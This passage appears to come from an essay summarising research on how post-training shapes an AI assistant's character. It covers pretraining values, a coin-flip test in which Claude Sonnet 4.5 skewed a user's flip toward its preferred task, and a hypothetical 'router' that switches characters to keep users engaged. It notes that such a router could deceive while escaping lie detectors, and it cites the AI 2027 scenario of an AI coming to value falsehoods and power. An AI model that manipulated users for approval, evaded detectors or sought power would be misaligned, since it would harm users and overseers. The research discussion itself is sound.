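This seems to conflict with the experiment by Tice and colleagues, where documents added late in training were effective. The difference may be due to the tests. Tice and colleagues added documents about high-stakes decisions by AIs and then asked about such decisions, while Minder and colleagues tested whether general values carried over to new dilemmas. Late training may be enough for familiar situations but not for unfamiliar ones.

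The benefit in the dilemmas also depended on SFT. When Minder and colleagues replaced the matching SFT answers with ordinary ones, most of the benefit disappeared, so later training had to connect the character learned in pretraining to the Assistant. They conclude that post-training "cannot install values that were not learned in pretraining". This claim goes further than their evidence, because their post-training consisted only of SFT, usually on 300,000 conversations. They also leave open whether the character would survive reinforcement learning.

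### A coin flip in the user's message

If post-training only chose a character for the Assistant, it should not change what the model expects users to write. Marks and colleagues tested this with an unfinished message in which a user promised to flip a coin. Heads meant the Assistant would get a question about the probability of a dice roll, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer, and tails meant it would have to help poison a city's water. The message broke off just before the result of the flip.

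Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The effect appeared across 50 versions of the test, with different tasks and with heads and tails swapped. The base model gave each result a probability of about 50%, as a good predictor should.

A KL penalty would do little to prevent this, because moving from even odds to odds of 88 to 1 adds only about 0.6 nats of KL divergence. The penalty covers only the Assistant's answers, so the change might never appear in the training log.

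The result rules out the strict view that an assistant is still a pure predictor of pretraining text. Marks and colleagues see several possible explanations and don't think the evidence settles the matter. The Assistant's traits may have spread to everything the model writes, including words it attributes to other people. The model may have learned to expect events to turn out as the Assistant would prefer. Or the network itself may have acquired preferences that resemble the Assistant's.

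Post-training also creates some internal features that the base model lacks, many of them related to refusals or the dialogue format. In one study, these made up under 1% of the features examined. Training also affects some characters more than others. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) measured how describing a persona with each of 57 attributes changed models' answers, before and after training. Training strengthened the effects of some attributes and weakened others, so it did more than make the models generally better or worse at playing roles.

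### Whether fine-tuning teaches or elicits

Many developers share OpenAI's view of InstructGPT, that post-training mostly brings out abilities a model already has. Marks and colleagues reason that the less post-training adds, the more of an assistant's behavior should be explained by characters learned in pretraining. They cite evidence for and against OpenAI's view. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that language models struggle to learn new encryption schemes that are uncommon in pretraining data. Donoway and colleagues (2025) found that small pretrained models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles seemed to learn to solve them from scratch.

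Both findings could be right, since how much fine-tuning can teach may depend on the skill and the size of the model. The dispute has limited bearing on whether a model pursues approval, because its aims could change separately from its abilities. A developer could teach a model to play chess without changing the aims of the character that plays, and a model could start pursuing approval using only abilities it already had, since base models know a great deal about what people like to hear.

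### The router

Marks and colleagues describe how a system could pursue approval even though none of its characters wants it. Suppose a developer rewards a model for keeping users engaged. The model could learn to switch characters whenever it estimates that a user is probably getting bored. Each character might be sincere and have no interest in holding anyone's attention, but the choice among them would serve to keep users engaged. Marks and colleagues call the mechanism that makes this choice a router.

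Ordinary RLHF rewards something similar. Suppose a reference model answers half the time as a warm friend and half the time as a blunt expert. Lonely users rate the friend one point higher, and skeptical users rate the expert one point higher. At β = 1, the best policy gives each group its preferred character 73% of the time. At β = 0.1, it does so more than 99.99% of the time, with a KL divergence of only 0.69 nats. The reference model could easily have produced any of these answers, but approval almost completely determines which character responds.

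In this case, the system would be partly an imitator and partly an approval maximizer. It would imitate a plausible person within each answer, but it would optimize strongly for approval when choosing whom to imitate. It could score no higher than its most pleasing character, so it would still score lower than a system that searched all possible text for the highest score.

Marks and colleagues expect a router to be simple compared with the characters it chooses among, so its effective goal should be easy to predict from its training, and it might stop working in unfamiliar situations. But it could also deceive without any character telling a lie. For example, a model trained to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics could respond to questions about them by switching to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. One reader suggested checking whether a detector trained on lying characters would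 catch this. It might not, because the character speaking doesn't know about those Olympics.

Nobody has shown that current assistants contain such a router. But another reader wondered whether GPT-4o had learned to maximize engagement in post-training, since some of its more unhealthy relationships with users seemed to resemble nothing in the pretraining data.

### Larger-scale post-training

Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behavior without drawing on human characters. Networks that began with random weights and saw no human games have learned to play chess and Go better than any person. Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect language models to be different. Post-training may add little new, and adapting an existing character is an easy way to produce the behavior developers reward.

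Marks and colleagues expect the first reason to weaken as post-training grows, because longer training gives a model more opportunity to develop aims that belong to no character. The second could fail if developers train models for work unlike anything a person does, such as directly running hundreds of factories at once. But post-training grew substantially in 2025, and they did not find that the theory had become a worse guide to assistants' behavior, though they describe this as an intuition and have no measurement to support it.

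The Assistant could also change gradually without anything replacing it. In a discussion of the essay, a reader pointed to the *AI 2027* scenario, in which reinforcement learning on difficult tasks slowly distorts an honest and helpful character. The AI first learns to treat convenient falsehoods as acceptable, and later to value knowledge and power for their own sake. The resulting character would still be descended from the Assistant, but it would no longer resemble anyone in the pretraining data.
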